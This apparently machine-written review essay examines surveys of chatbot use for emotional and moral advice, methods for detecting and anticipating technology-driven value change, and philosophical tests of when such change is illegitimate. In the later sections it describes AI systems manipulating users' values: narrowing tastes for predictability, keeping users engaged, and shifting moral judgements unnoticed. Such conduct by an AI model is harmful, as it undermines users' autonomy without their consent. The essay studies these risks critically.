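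| Survey | What it counted | Share of UK adults |
|---|---|---|
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | Having used a chatbot to manage stress, process emotions or reflect on personal matters | 59% |
| AI Security Institute | Using AI, including voice assistants such as Alexa, for emotional support or social interaction | About 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | Using a chatbot at least weekly, and at least occasionally for personal and emotional support | About 21% |

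The surveys differ in what they counted and whom they recruited, so a figure almost two-thirds lower within weeks does not show that the habit declined. Enock and Margetts matched their sample to the population by age, gender and region, but drew it from volunteers on an online platform. In their sample, 93% had used a chatbot, whereas an Ipsos study they cite found 58% in 2026. Their figures for the whole population are therefore probably too high.

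Estimates of AI companion use also depend on how surveys define a companion and which age groups they sample. A fifth of Enock and Margetts' sample had used an AI companion, while Electronic Specifier's *Four in five young people in the UK* reports a much higher figure from the Autonomy Institute, a think tank that surveyed only young people.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions, alongside *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), which announced new survey results. According to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026), the survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Of the children who used the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the past six months. Among these users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or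 someone to talk to.

Children of the Digital Age notes that a child who asks a chatbot for advice may not think of it as company, and reports that the discussion paper looks beyond single harmful messages. It gives its own example of a child who repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle quarrels with friends. Every answer could be harmless, but the child might stop discussing the quarrels with those friends. A survey limited to upsetting messages would miss this change.

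### Trust and moral advice

Enock and Margetts also asked people, including non-users, how much they trusted different sources of information. On personal relationships, 38% trusted chatbots at least somewhat, compared with 63% to 71% on health, law, elections and other public matters. On relationships, people trusted friends and family, experts and online search more than chatbots, but trusted newspapers, television and social media less.

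A poll by the price-comparison company Uswitch seems to show much greater trust, but its figure covers only people who had chosen to ask a chatbot for personal advice. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports that 48% of them trusted the chatbot at least as much as a friend or relative. This group leaves out most people who distrust chatbots.

*In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 348 Americans in March 2025 and 347 others that September. Participants answered the question "How often do you seek moral advice from an AI chatbot?" on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more). They also reported how religious they were and how often they prayed or attended services. The more religious participants were more open to seeking moral advice from AI, although religious leaders have warned against relying on it for spiritual guidance.

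The main explanation in the analysis was that religious participants sought more moral advice in general. The researchers asked them about 13 other sources of advice, none of them religious or AI. Someone who consults her sister, her colleagues and her doctor may add a chatbot to the list. Religious participants also tended to see chatbots as more authoritative on moral questions, which explained a smaller part of the link.

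The two surveys can't show whether that authority grew between March and September, because the question changed. The first asked whether chatbots were trusted authorities for giving "accurate moral advice", and the second dropped "accurate". The second version is easier to agree with, so the new wording alone might explain a rise in agreement. An earlier study, *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), asked 286 people how willing they were to consider asking AI for moral advice. Their average answer was 2.38, where 3 meant "somewhat". That result can't serve as a baseline either, because being willing to consider asking AI for advice isn't the same as asking for it.

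### Why one survey cannot show change

Suppose a survey asks adults to rate, from 0 to 100, how much family loyalty matters in their decisions. Heavy chatbot users average 56 and everyone else averages 62. A newspaper might report that chatbots are weakening family loyalty.

But people who already cared less about family loyalty may have been quicker to take their troubles to a chatbot, which researchers call selection. If using the chatbot lowered people's ratings of family loyalty, that is influence. A common cause is something that affects both habits and values. For example, people who move far away for work may find it harder to find a convenient time to ring their families, and may also come to give family duties less weight. Their ratings would be lower even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

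The UK trust figures raise the same problem. Depending on the topic, the odds that a regular user trusted chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times those for other people. Use may build trust, trust may encourage use, or confidence with computers may increase both. Odds ratios also make the gap sound larger than percentages do. If 40% of other people trusted chatbots, odds four times as high would mean that 73% of regular users did.

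Researchers can match people only on characteristics they have measured. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that people who used chatbots for emotional support differed from non-users in age, education, social status, marriage and religion. In their model of users' attitudes to this kind of support, country accounted for only 4% to 6% of the variation left after allowing for these characteristics. This low percentage doesn't establish their conclusion that demographics matter more than country, because most of the remaining variation could come from things the model left out, such as loneliness or having a friend nearby.

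Measuring people twice is a more reliable way to detect change than asking them whether they have changed. In the Uswitch poll, 21% of users said they opened up to friends and family more since turning to AI, and 16% said less, but these answers depended on users remembering how open they used to be. In the experiments on writing assistants, using the assistant slightly altered people's memories of their earlier opinions.

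### What repeated interviews add

In a panel, a type of longitudinal survey, researchers interview the same people several times. Suppose they had also interviewed everyone in the loyalty example a year earlier, before any of them used a chatbot heavily. The table shows three simple patterns they might find.

| Explanation | Future heavy users, before and after starting | Everyone else, before and after | Further clue |
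|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 56, then 56 | 62, then 62 | The gap was there before the habit |
| Influence | 62, then 56 | 62, then 62 | Ratings fall after the habit begins, even among people whose lives are otherwise unchanged |
| Common cause, such as moving away | 62, then 56 | 62, then nearly 62 | The few people who moved but didn't take up chatbots also gave lower ratings |

A bereavement, separation, new job or move can lead someone both to use a chatbot more and to change their values. In survey data, this looks almost the same as the chatbot changing their values, unless researchers also asked about such events. A panel survey therefore needs to record these events as well as chatbot use. It also needs frequent interviews, because a survey held only each January would pick up a separation in March and a chatbot habit begun in April at the same time, and researchers couldn't tell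 which came first.

Following the same people also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 400 people rate loyalty in two successive years, with a standard deviation of 20 points each year, and their ratings correlate at 0.7 between years. The margin of error for the average change is about 1.5 points. With a new sample of 400 each year, it would be about 2.8 points.

A panel started now would be too late to record many people's values from before they used AI. More than half of the regular users in the UK survey had started over a year earlier. Panels that recorded people's values before November 2022 could avoid this problem by adding questions about AI.

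### Age, period and generation

Insights' *New Research From Barna Finds Young Christians Turning to Chatbots* reports that 40% of Gen Z and Millennial respondents considered AI advice as trustworthy as a pastor's. This might be an age effect, if people become more attached to their churches as they get older. It might be a generational effect, if people who grew up with computers keep this attitude for life. Or it might be a period effect, if trust in AI is rising at every age.

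Suppose 40% of 25-year-olds and 20% of 45-year-olds hold a particular view in 2026. Twenty years later, researchers survey the younger group again, now aged 45, and 40% still hold it. The generation may have kept its opinion, but the result would be the same if growing older had lowered the figure by 20 points while events since 2026 had raised it by 20.

Adding other age groups doesn't necessarily help. If each generation starts out 20 points more trusting than the one 20 years older, both explanations predict 60% among the new 25-year-olds and 20% among the 65-year-olds. A person's age is always the survey year minus the year of birth, so even a perfect panel can't separate steady trends in age, survey year and birth year without outside information, such as older records of how people's trust in clergy changes with age. Sudden changes are easier to interpret, because ageing couldn't explain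 a jump in trust at every age within months of a product's release.

### Automation and religious decline

Before chatbots became common, researchers had tried to link AI with a change in what people value. *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* (Jackson, Yam and colleagues, 2023) starts from the idea that people use religion partly to solve practical problems, such as illness or bad harvests. If machines seem able to solve these problems, people may feel less need for God.

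The researchers first compared 68 countries between 2006 and 2019, using industrial robots as their measure of automation. More than two million people had said whether religion was an important part of their daily lives. The importance of religion fell by about 3% per decade in countries with many robots, and it barely changed in countries with few. These estimates allow for wealth, population, mobile phones, electricity and attitudes to having children. But they don't show that the people who encountered robots were the ones who lost interest in religion.

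Jackson and colleagues followed 69,021 people in New Zealand over 11 years. They estimated each person's exposure to AI from how important programming was to that person's occupation, according to Chicago Booth. People one standard deviation above average in exposure were 45% less likely to believe in God. This could reflect selection, since non-believers may be more attracted to programming. More usefully, exposure was also linked to a decline in the same person's belief over time.

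This rules out fixed differences between people, such as a religious childhood, as the whole explanation. But a change of job can also bring new colleagues, a different city or a university course, any of which might affect someone's faith. The measure is also indirect, since a web developer in 2012 would have scored high without using anything like a modern chatbot. Jackson and colleagues added a study of an Indonesian organisation that was introducing AI, and an experiment in which learning about automation reduced religious conviction, at least temporarily, compared with learning about other scientific advances. Together, these studies make it more plausible that automation affects religious faith, but the experiment can't show that the effect lasts for years.

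In later surveys, Zheng and colleagues found religious people more open to a chatbot's moral advice, and Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that religious users had more positive attitudes to chatbots' emotional support. These results are compatible with the New Zealand panel, though they seem to point the other way, because religious people could be keener to consult chatbots and still become less religious as they do so. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people several times about both their faith and their use of chatbots.

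### How little a small panel can tell

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German technical university in three waves over about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Some people left between waves and others joined. Daily use of AI rose from 11 of 21 people in the first wave to 22 of 23 in the third. Chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise, but new participants may have been keener on AI. The paper also reports a 2.7-fold increase in the share of participants who combined thinking, internet searches and ChatGPT in one particular way, from 3 of 21 people to 9 of 23.

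Norms about cheating would be hard to track in groups of this size. Suppose 12 of 21 people say in a first survey that using AI on an assignment is cheating, and 9 of 23 say so six months later. The fall from 57% to 39% could reflect a loosening norm, but if the two surveys included different people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four. The gap would have to reach about 30 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

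A small group can show more reliably that people's judgments of AI use depend on context. If nearly all of the 21 people object to AI in an exam but not in a work report, the difference is clear within the group, because everyone judged both cases. The result still describes volunteers at one university, where people may be unusually comfortable with AI. Hümmer and colleagues call their results exploratory and make no causal claims.

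### Questions for established surveys

A larger panel that regularly records both chatbot use and value priorities would fill a gap. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) recommends that the UK's AI Security Institute collect longitudinal data on companion use through interviews, surveys, donated records or experiments. It may be cheaper to add a few questions about AI to surveys that already measure values.

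The European Social Survey has included a short version of Schwartz's values questionnaire since 2002. It and the World Values Survey interview different people in each round, so they are better at tracking countries than individuals. Existing panel surveys could use the same questions to follow individuals.

| Possible question | What it would add |
|---|---|
| In the past four weeks, how often have you asked a chatbot what to do about a problem with another person? | A specific habit and period, instead of "emotional support" |
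| The last time you had such a problem, whom did you consult first? | Whether chatbots are taking the place of friends, relatives or professionals |
| Is it acceptable to let a chatbot write a condolence letter? An essay? A job application? | Approval of particular practices |
| What would most of your friends say about each of these? | The shared expectation that makes up a norm |
| Would you call a chatbot a friend? What must a friend be able to do? | A change in the meaning of friendship |
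| Have you moved, changed jobs, separated or lost someone close since the last interview? | Possible common causes |

The question about friends' opinions is especially useful because people may misjudge what others think. If 70% of a town privately accepts AI-written condolence letters but most people expect their friends to object, the norm against such letters could collapse quickly once a few people admit to using a chatbot.

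Survey questions should keep the same wording from year to year, even if products change. When researchers have to replace "chatbot" with a newer term, they can randomly assign half the participants to the old question and half to the new one. The difference between the two groups' answers estimates the effect of the new wording, which researchers can subtract before comparing that year's answers with earlier ones.

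## Studying moral effects before a technology is in use

Researchers can't survey people about a product's effects until people have used it, and by then the designers have made most of their choices. To start earlier, researchers can write scenarios, put volunteers in a simulated future, or read what people say about a product that only a few have tried.

Researchers who study a technology's moral effects before it is in use have to anticipate changes in moral opinion as well as in behaviour. Swierstra (2013), in *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change*, points out that a new technology can unsettle the norms people use to judge it. For example, a committee assessing the contraceptive pill in 1955 would probably have counted an increase in premarital sex as a harm, but many of the members' grandchildren would have disagreed.

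### How to write a technomoral scenario

A technomoral scenario describes how people might live with a future technology and argue about it. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink developed the method in *Exploring techno-moral change* (2009) to inform public debate. The method relies on recurring patterns in moral arguments about technology. For example, one person promises that a technology will give people more freedom of choice, and another replies that soon nobody will be free to refuse it.

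The three scenarios in *Obesity in 2020* (Swierstra and Keulartz, 2011) show the steps. The first is to start from a present practice and the moral disagreement within it. Some people blamed obesity on the individual, some on food companies and other surroundings, and some on the body. The next step is to separate what seems nearly certain, such as an ageing population, from what is uncertain. Swierstra and Keulartz didn't know whether genetic research would produce a cure or only better prevention, so two of their scenarios have no cure and the third has a pill.

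Next, the scenario writer introduces the technology and asks what people can now do, what rights and duties they will claim, who becomes responsible for what, who pays and who benefits, and how people's idea of a good life changes. Finally, the writer adds characters who oppose the new morality, because no moral change is accepted by everyone. Swierstra and Keulartz gave each scenario a narrator who approves of the new morality, to keep their own opinions out of the story.

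A scenario can also trace how a routine forms without debate. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) does this for drone swarms that help emergency crews find victims. If the screen puts certain alerts first, crews get used to handling those first, and training manuals may later describe this as the correct procedure. Victims whose needs the sensors can't measure might then get less help, although nobody decided this. Longo works within a Dutch project that is developing such swarms, so its engineers could still change the screen.

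### Doctors, patients and AI agents

Ranisch and Salloch (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to medicine in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*. They use "agentic AI" to mean a network of AI programs that pursues a goal in many steps, such as ordering tests or adjusting a dose, with little human help. In an example they borrow from other researchers, a woman with pelvic pain consults such a network. One program acts as her general practitioner and reads data from her wearable devices, while others handle radiology, surgery, appointments and insurance.

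In the present practice, a vulnerable person meets an expert, who owes her confidentiality and, since the later twentieth century, respect for her own decisions. Ranisch and Salloch trace what might change in this practice, using Danaher and Sætra's division of changes into those affecting decisions, relationships and perception.

If the network becomes better at diagnosis than doctors, a doctor who doesn't use it may seem negligent. Her work may resemble supervising a team of junior colleagues, and when the network disagrees with her, she and the patient will have to choose between its advice and hers. The patient may have to give up some privacy, because the network needs a lot of data to work well. If it makes a mistake, there may be nobody who is clearly responsible.

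Patients may also expect a doctor to explain and vouch for recommendations she didn't make. Someone used to a program that is always available, friendly and confident may lose patience with a doctor who admits she isn't sure. Better-informed patients could talk to doctors on more equal terms, but doctors might lose some of their authority.

Perceptions might change more slowly. If the network draws on people's everyday digital behaviour, ordinary life becomes medical data and health becomes something to improve constantly. If patients find simulated sympathy as satisfying as a doctor's, they may start to see empathy as a technique and value human presence less.

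Ranisch and Salloch call this "informed speculation" and aim to identify realistic possibilities rather than predict the future. They have evidence for some of their starting points, such as research in which people rated chatbots as more empathic than doctors. The moral consequences are conjecture, and some could go either way. Accurate machines might make people less forgiving of doctors' mistakes, or more forgiving once they see that machines make mistakes too. As with Danaher and Sætra's framework, neither outcome would count against the analysis.

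A researcher could test the prediction that using a personal health agent leads patients to see doctors who admit uncertainty as less competent. She might give a random half of 400 patients an agent for six months, then show all of them the same video of a doctor admitting uncertainty. If the patients with the agent didn't rate the doctor as less competent than the other patients did, that would be evidence against the prediction.

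### An imagined obesity pill and the real drugs

The obesity scenarios are old enough to compare with what happened. American regulators approved semaglutide for diabetes in 2017 (as Ozempic) and for weight loss in 2021 (as Wegovy). It is one of the GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a hormone. *Beyond the prescription* (Jensen, Gualano and colleagues, 2025) describes the social effects of these drugs, drawing on studies of users in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the United States and online communities. The table compares its observations with the scenario that included a pill.

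| In the scenario for 2020 | What Jensen and colleagues observed |
|---|---|
| A drug for a small group of patients spreads to healthy people, who easily get it online | People with no medical need take the drugs, and many in Japan buy them from online clinics |
| Those who can afford the drug stay thin, and obesity becomes a sign of low income | In Brazil and Denmark, better-off people appear to use the drugs most, although obesity is more common among poorer people |
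| People enjoy their food and skip the gym without gaining weight | Users are relieved to think less about food, and some put up with severe nausea and vomiting |
| People see obesity as a disease instead of a sin | Danish patients raise the subject of weight with their doctors more readily, but stigma may be getting worse |

Swierstra and Keulartz were right that use would spread beyond the sick, and their date was off by only a year. They were wrong about the pleasure because they imagined a drug that let people eat freely, whereas the real drugs reduce appetite.

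The moral prediction is harder to assess. *An experimental investigation of the stigmatization of weight loss and regain* describes an earlier experiment in which people thought less of someone who had lost weight with a GLP-1 drug than of someone who had dieted and exercised, because they saw the drug as a shortcut. According to the review *Beyond Weight Loss*, people sometimes judged slim women who used the drugs even more harshly. In the 2011 scenario, a few conservatives make the same complaint, insisting that a healthy weight only counts if it reflects a strong character. Swierstra and Keulartz foresaw the argument but seem to have underestimated its appeal.

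However, the experiments compare two ways of losing weight, so they don't show whether people blame others less for being fat than they did in 2011, which was the scenario's subject. Testing that would require asking the same survey question in both periods. The scenario's narrator also celebrates that weight is finally a free choice, whereas Freeman and Emerick, in *Ozempic, Coerced Weight-Loss, and Threats to Rationality*, argue that pressure to lose weight is growing. They report that use of such drugs among people without diabetes rose by 700% in four years.

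One of the three scenarios included a cure and two did not, so together they could not have been wrong about whether one would arrive. They could more easily be wrong where they agreed. For example, in both scenarios without a cure, the Dutch national health council recommends in 2012 that everyone have regular genetic tests, and nothing like that has become routine.

Researchers seldom seem to check old scenarios against later events. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) reviewed 59 papers from the previous decade that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies, and sorted them by main aim. The most common aim was learning what the people affected need and value (22 papers), followed by helping marginalised groups imagine their own futures (12), provoking ethical reflection (10), anticipating threats (10) and exploring reactions to new devices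 (5). None of these categories covers such checks.

### Science fiction science

Scenario writers have to guess how people would react to a new technology. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes measuring those reactions in experiments. Researchers recruit volunteers, place them in different versions of a simulated future, and record what they think and do.

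Suppose researchers want to study a program that detects lies in everyday messages, which Rahwan and colleagues think may soon be possible. They could ask 300 volunteers to read statements by strangers and decide whether to accuse anyone of lying, with a small fine for each false accusation. A randomly chosen half could consult the program. If they accused more people than the rest did, that would be evidence that such a program makes people more willing to accuse others, at least strangers.

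The best-known example concerns self-driving cars. From 2016, Rahwan, Shariff, Bonnefon and others asked people what such a car should do if it couldn't avoid hitting someone. Their participants thought cars should save as many lives as possible, but preferred to buy one that put its passengers first. In a later study, the Moral Machine, people around the world chose between pictures of two possible accidents. The pictures varied several features at once, so the researchers could estimate how much weight people gave to each. They collected over 40 million decisions and found differences between cultures. More recent studies have used virtual reality to put participants inside the car.

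Researchers studied cooperation with machines long before chatbots became common. They used repeated games in which each player gains by cheating in a single round but both do better if they keep cooperating. People cooperated less with a cooperative machine than with another person, because they considered it acceptable to exploit a machine. In a study of obedience, experimenters secretly controlled the decisions of a robot that acted as the boss.

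A written description of a future technology is easy to produce, but participants fill its gaps with their own ideas, including some from films. Pictures, mock apps, virtual reality and staged settings leave participants less to imagine. A few teams have built living quarters to simulate a mission to Mars. But a more detailed simulation may also steer participants towards the future the experimenters expect.

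Even a convincing simulation can mislead. People are poor at predicting their own feelings, so volunteers may react differently from real users. The technology may also turn out differently from the simulated version. About twenty years ago, researchers asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities, but nanotechnology hasn't developed in that direction. Society can change too, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

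Rahwan and colleagues therefore recommend studying technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes, and effects that are moderate and appear quickly. For example, an experiment can measure whether people think parents should be allowed to choose an embryo's traits, but it can hardly show how the stigma attached to rejected traits would change over time. For the same reason, they suggest dividing AI into narrower applications, such as automated medical triage. Their advice improves the experiments, but studying only quick effects excludes most restructuring, which takes years.

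The method's numerical results can be checked against later behaviour. Researchers could now repeat the cooperation games with AI agents that already negotiate for companies. The car dilemmas will be harder to check because such accidents are rare. Laws may also decide how cars behave, so that buyers never have to choose between a car that favours passengers and one that favours pedestrians. Rahwan and colleagues report that the dilemma studies have already influenced legislation, so such a study can help prevent the behaviour it predicted.

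### First reactions to Google Glass

When a product is already in limited release, researchers can study how people respond to it without simulating anything. Google began selling its Glass spectacles to selected testers in 2013, when many people had heard of them but few had worn them. In *Ethics from Within*, Kudina and Verbeek (2019) examined online discussions of Glass to see how people were giving privacy new meanings.

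The researcher first collects comments and picks out those about privacy, then asks what each person seems to mean by it and how that differs from older meanings. Suppose one commenter objects to strangers filming her in a bar. She is claiming some privacy in a public place, which the idea of privacy as one's own space doesn't cover. If someone replies that any phone can already film her, she has to explain why a camera at eye level is worse. She might answer that people can see when someone holds up a phone. Privacy now includes knowing whether one is being filmed, which perhaps neither of them had considered before.

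Kudina and Verbeek call this "morality in the making" and claim to offer only a modest kind of anticipation. Unlike scenario writers, they didn't have to invent either side of the argument. But people who comment online tend to have strong opinions, and most of those discussing Glass had probably only seen it in videos. They may also have been reacting to its novelty, and their comments don't show how they would treat someone wearing it.

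Other researchers can read the same comments and dispute what they mean, so they can catch errors of interpretation. Finding out whether the new meanings last is harder. Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January 2015, before most people had met anyone wearing it. Meta has since sold millions of pairs of camera glasses with a small light that comes on during filming. Researchers could now check whether people still raise the objections they raised in 2013, and whether they ask wearers to take the glasses off. If hardly anyone minds any more, the redefinition of privacy was a temporary response to an unfamiliar device.

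### Whose worries the scenarios contain

One objection to scenarios is that they mainly reflect their writers' worries. The obesity scenarios lend this some support, since they match the three sides of a debate already under way. Ranisch and Salloch also reach many of their conclusions by supposing that agentic AI will worsen a known problem with medical AI. This is reasonable, but it is unlikely to reveal an entirely new kind of effect.

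Including more people would at least bring in a wider range of worries. Barnett and colleagues reviewed 59 papers. In 21 of them, participants only rated, chose between or commented on what they were given, and in 19 of those 21, experts alone had written the scenarios. People without professional expertise wrote the scenarios and controlled the outcome in only five papers. One team working on smart-home devices took a middle course and let social housing tenants change the researchers' imagined future and describe what it would mean in their own homes.

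Defenders can reply that a scenario is useful if it widens the range of effects that later studies look for, even if it never comes true. A trial of the obesity pill, for example, would normally measure weight and side effects, but not whether the neighbours think a patient has cheated. Swierstra and Keulartz described that reaction years before psychologists measured it. Similarly, a developer testing a health agent would check its diagnoses, but after reading Ranisch and Salloch might also ask how patients now regard a doctor who is unsure.

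This only helps if somebody runs the tests. Rahwan and colleagues suggest that experimenters take their topics from people who write scenarios. The experimenters would have to choose which effects to test, since testing every possible one would produce false alarms.

Any list of effects made before a technology is in use will miss some. In Denmark, Jensen and colleagues found people counting the clicks on their injection pens to save part of a dose, and in the United States they found couples sharing one prescription. Neither habit appears in the pill scenario, where the drug is easy to get. The researchers learned of both habits by talking to people already taking the drugs.

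## Which changes in values are objectionable

Suppose a company finds that many of its chatbot's users have come to care more about their careers and less about their families. These users might be neglecting their parents, or escaping duties they never wanted.

One of these users could be Maria, an invented teacher who talks to the chatbot most evenings for two years, at first about lesson plans and later about whether to apply for promotion. At the start, she would have turned down any job that took her away from her parents. Now she runs a school in another city, visits them twice a year and thinks her old priorities were a little timid. No study has shown such a lasting shift. The move towards personal focus that Rahman and colleagues measured had almost disappeared by the next dilemma.

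### The Value Change Problem

*The Value Change Problem*, a series of essays by Nora Ammann, argues that developers have to deal with cases like Maria's. Ammann's premises are that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems can affect how values change. Developers should therefore avoid causing illegitimate changes or preventing legitimate ones.

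Ammann thinks values must be malleable because people keep meeting situations they have never considered and have to work out what matters in them. A sceptic could reply that our deepest values stay fixed and we only find better ways to serve them. On this view, Maria may always have wanted to be useful, and discovered that she could be more useful running a school. Ammann answers that we can always invent a deeper value to explain any change, so no change could count as evidence against the sceptic's theory.

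The sceptic is right about some changes, though. If Maria moved because the chatbot accurately told her how small a teacher's pension would be, she learned a fact, and few people would object. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this kind of learning from genuine value change, in which the new preferences are no better informed or more rational than the old ones. We assume that Maria's change was genuine.

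To show that legitimacy matters, Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something and goes to concerts until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. They end up with the same taste, so the problem in Elsa's case must be how she acquired it. Ammann judges the process because changing someone's values also changes the standard by which they would judge the result.

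### Causing change and preventing it

AI systems may change people's values illegitimately. *Risks from causing illegitimate value change*, the fourth essay in the series, applies the concept of performative power, a firm's ability to change the behaviour of the people who use its system. An assistant that orders someone's dinner could make fewer mistakes by narrowing her tastes until she always wanted a burger and fries, just as a news website might make its readers' tastes more predictable.

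A researcher who commented on the essay objects that most recommendation systems optimize only for the next click, which can make people less predictable. The researcher also points out that even a well-meaning firm would face the problem, because nobody knows how to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann largely agrees, and attributes the pressure towards predictability partly to the economic setting in which firms use these systems.

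The other risk is that AI systems will prevent legitimate changes in values. Mathematical models of lock-in describe one way this could happen, and Ammann describes another, based on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value collapse. Our values guide what we notice, so when we turn a value into an explicit measure, we pay more attention to what it measures and less to everything else. A university that ranks students by their grades may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom, and then have little chance of discovering that grades leave out something it cares about.

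AI could make value collapse more likely by applying explicit criteria more consistently than people do. Someone reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. A program that scores applications against the firm's existing criteria would reject the candidate, and the firm would not discover its mistake. Similarly, if Maria's assistant had recorded in the first week that her family came first, and then left distant jobs out of every search, she might never have found out that she wanted to run a school.

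Ammann doesn't claim that explicit measures always narrow people's attention. A school that starts counting incidents of bullying, for example, may notice more of them. The argument also rests on examples, so we don't know how often AI tools narrow people's attention.

### Whether the person is glad afterwards

The simplest test is to ask Maria whether she is glad her values changed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options, for example by listing the healthy meals first on a menu. Under their test, a nudge is acceptable if people who had all the relevant facts and were thinking clearly would afterwards judge that it had made them better off. Maria is glad, so the chatbot's influence passes the test.

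But that same influence may have produced her gladness. L. A. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it and tell you it is wonderful. Their advice is sincere, but they judge it by vampires' values. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you care about.

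*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) gives a more ordinary example. A government nudges someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting. She comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge, but she would have been glad even if the government had no right to interfere. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) adds that the test may give no single answer in such cases, because people might be happy whichever option they choose. Maria might have been just as glad if she had stayed near her parents.

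Asking people both before and after a change in their values doesn't settle whether the change is objectionable. Pettigrew imagines a person who slightly prefers becoming a parent to an excellent childless life. Parenthood would make her value her whole life far less, though she would still prefer being a parent to having no child. She would approve of a nudge toward parenthood both before and after becoming a parent, yet the nudge would leave her worse off.

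Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a series of selves at different times. The present self decides for all of them, so she should average their values, giving each self some weight unless its values are morally abhorrent. The table gives the present self three times the weight of the future self. The parents' numbers are Pettigrew's, and Maria's are made up for comparison. A nudge is acceptable only if the new life's average is higher than the value of the present life and the person also favours the new life on the same kind of calculation afterwards.

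| Case | Present life | New life, as valued now | New life, as valued later | New life, weighted average | Does the nudge pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent who grows to love the role | 12 | 8 | 128 | 38 | Yes |
| Parent who becomes unhappy | 120 | 128 | 12 | 99 | No |
| Maria | 12 | 8 | 30 | 13.5 | Yes |

Maria's result depends on the weights. If she gave her future self only a tenth of the total, the average would be 10.2 and the influence would fail. Pettigrew acknowledges that these weights are hard to discover and that many people have never set them.

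More seriously, stronger influence gets a better score. If the chatbot had made Maria value her career at 128 instead of 30, the chatbot would pass even if her future self had only 4% of the weight. For a similar reason, Carroll and colleagues object to judging an AI system by its users' final preferences, which they say gives the system "carte blanche" to influence people.

### How the change came about

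Ammann's own test depends on how far Maria directed the change and whether she could have slowed or stopped it. Her conversations fall between Daniel's concerts and Elsa's cult. She chose to have them, and nobody threatened her. But she asked for help with lesson plans, not with deciding what to care about, and the developer may have trained the chatbot to keep her talking. Ammann describes a similar case, in which a recommendation system gradually makes someone obsessed with jazz, and finds it neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

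Maria may also have had no particular evening on which she could have agreed to the change or refused it. Carel and Kidd (2020) argue in *Expanding transformative experience* that many transformative experiences build up over long periods.

A test of process requires an account of what people would value without improper influence. Sharma and colleagues instructed their classifier to look for changes in moral judgement that don't reflect the user's "authentic values", such as when a user adopts a confident verdict without thinking about it. But it is hard to say which of Maria's values are authentic. She learned devotion to her parents from them, long before she could question it. As Pettigrew notes, nobody can form their ends entirely on their own. If the chatbot's influence is objectionable because it shaped Maria's values without her consent, ordinary upbringing might be objectionable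 too.

Parents usually love their children and don't raise millions of them at once. These are good reasons to treat a chatbot differently, but they concern motive and scale, which a test of process alone leaves out.

The researcher who commented on Ammann's essay suggests another option, which is to judge the chatbot's actions by the values Maria would have had without it. This would limit the damage a system could do, but as the researcher concedes, it might also rule out improvements that only the system could have brought about.

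Even a chatbot that respects its users can move them in one direction. Rahman and colleagues' chatbots did so without recommending anything. Participants rated those conversations favourably, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the shift.

### Whether the person could have resisted or gone back

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that the more power an AI system has over people's preferences, the more important it is that those people can discover, contest and reverse its influence. In theory, Maria could do all three by reading the developer's published rules, arguing with the chatbot and deleting it.

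In practice, people can't resist an influence they don't notice, and even noticing may not be enough. Warning users that a writing assistant was biased didn't stop it from shifting their opinions. Maria also couldn't have made a fully informed choice at the start, because she couldn't know what her new life would be like. Paul (2019) makes the same point about a person deciding whether to become a vampire.

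She might still have had a view about how she wanted to change. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls for research into whether and how people want their own preferences to change. Maria, for instance, could have asked the chatbot to tell her if she stopped mentioning her parents. She could then have reconsidered while she still had her old priorities.

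Requiring that a change in values be reversible is too strict, because many good changes are hard to reverse. Most parents can't decide to stop loving a child, and someone who has seen how battery hens live may never enjoy cheap eggs again. A weaker requirement is that the person could go back if she wanted to. Maria meets it, since her parents have kept her room for her, but she doesn't want to go back. A contented cult member whose door is unlocked may also be able to leave and not want to. The test is therefore better for detecting coercion and addiction than for judging a change in what someone wants.

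### Whether the population keeps a range of values

Maria's new priorities don't threaten anyone else's. But if millions of people changed in the same way, a society's values could become less varied, even if each change was legitimate. Competition between companies may not prevent this, because the three chatbots in Rahman and colleagues' experiment came from different companies and all moved people in the same direction.

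Tomašev and colleagues cite other reasons for concern. In one study, models trained on human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal, wealthier and better-educated people. In another, with 15,000 participants in five countries, people's preferences varied substantially more than the answers of the language models tested. Both studies suggest a direction in which users' values might converge, though neither shows that they have. Variety is worth protecting partly because societies have often been wrong about how people should live. John Stuart Mill argued for freedom of speech on similar grounds.

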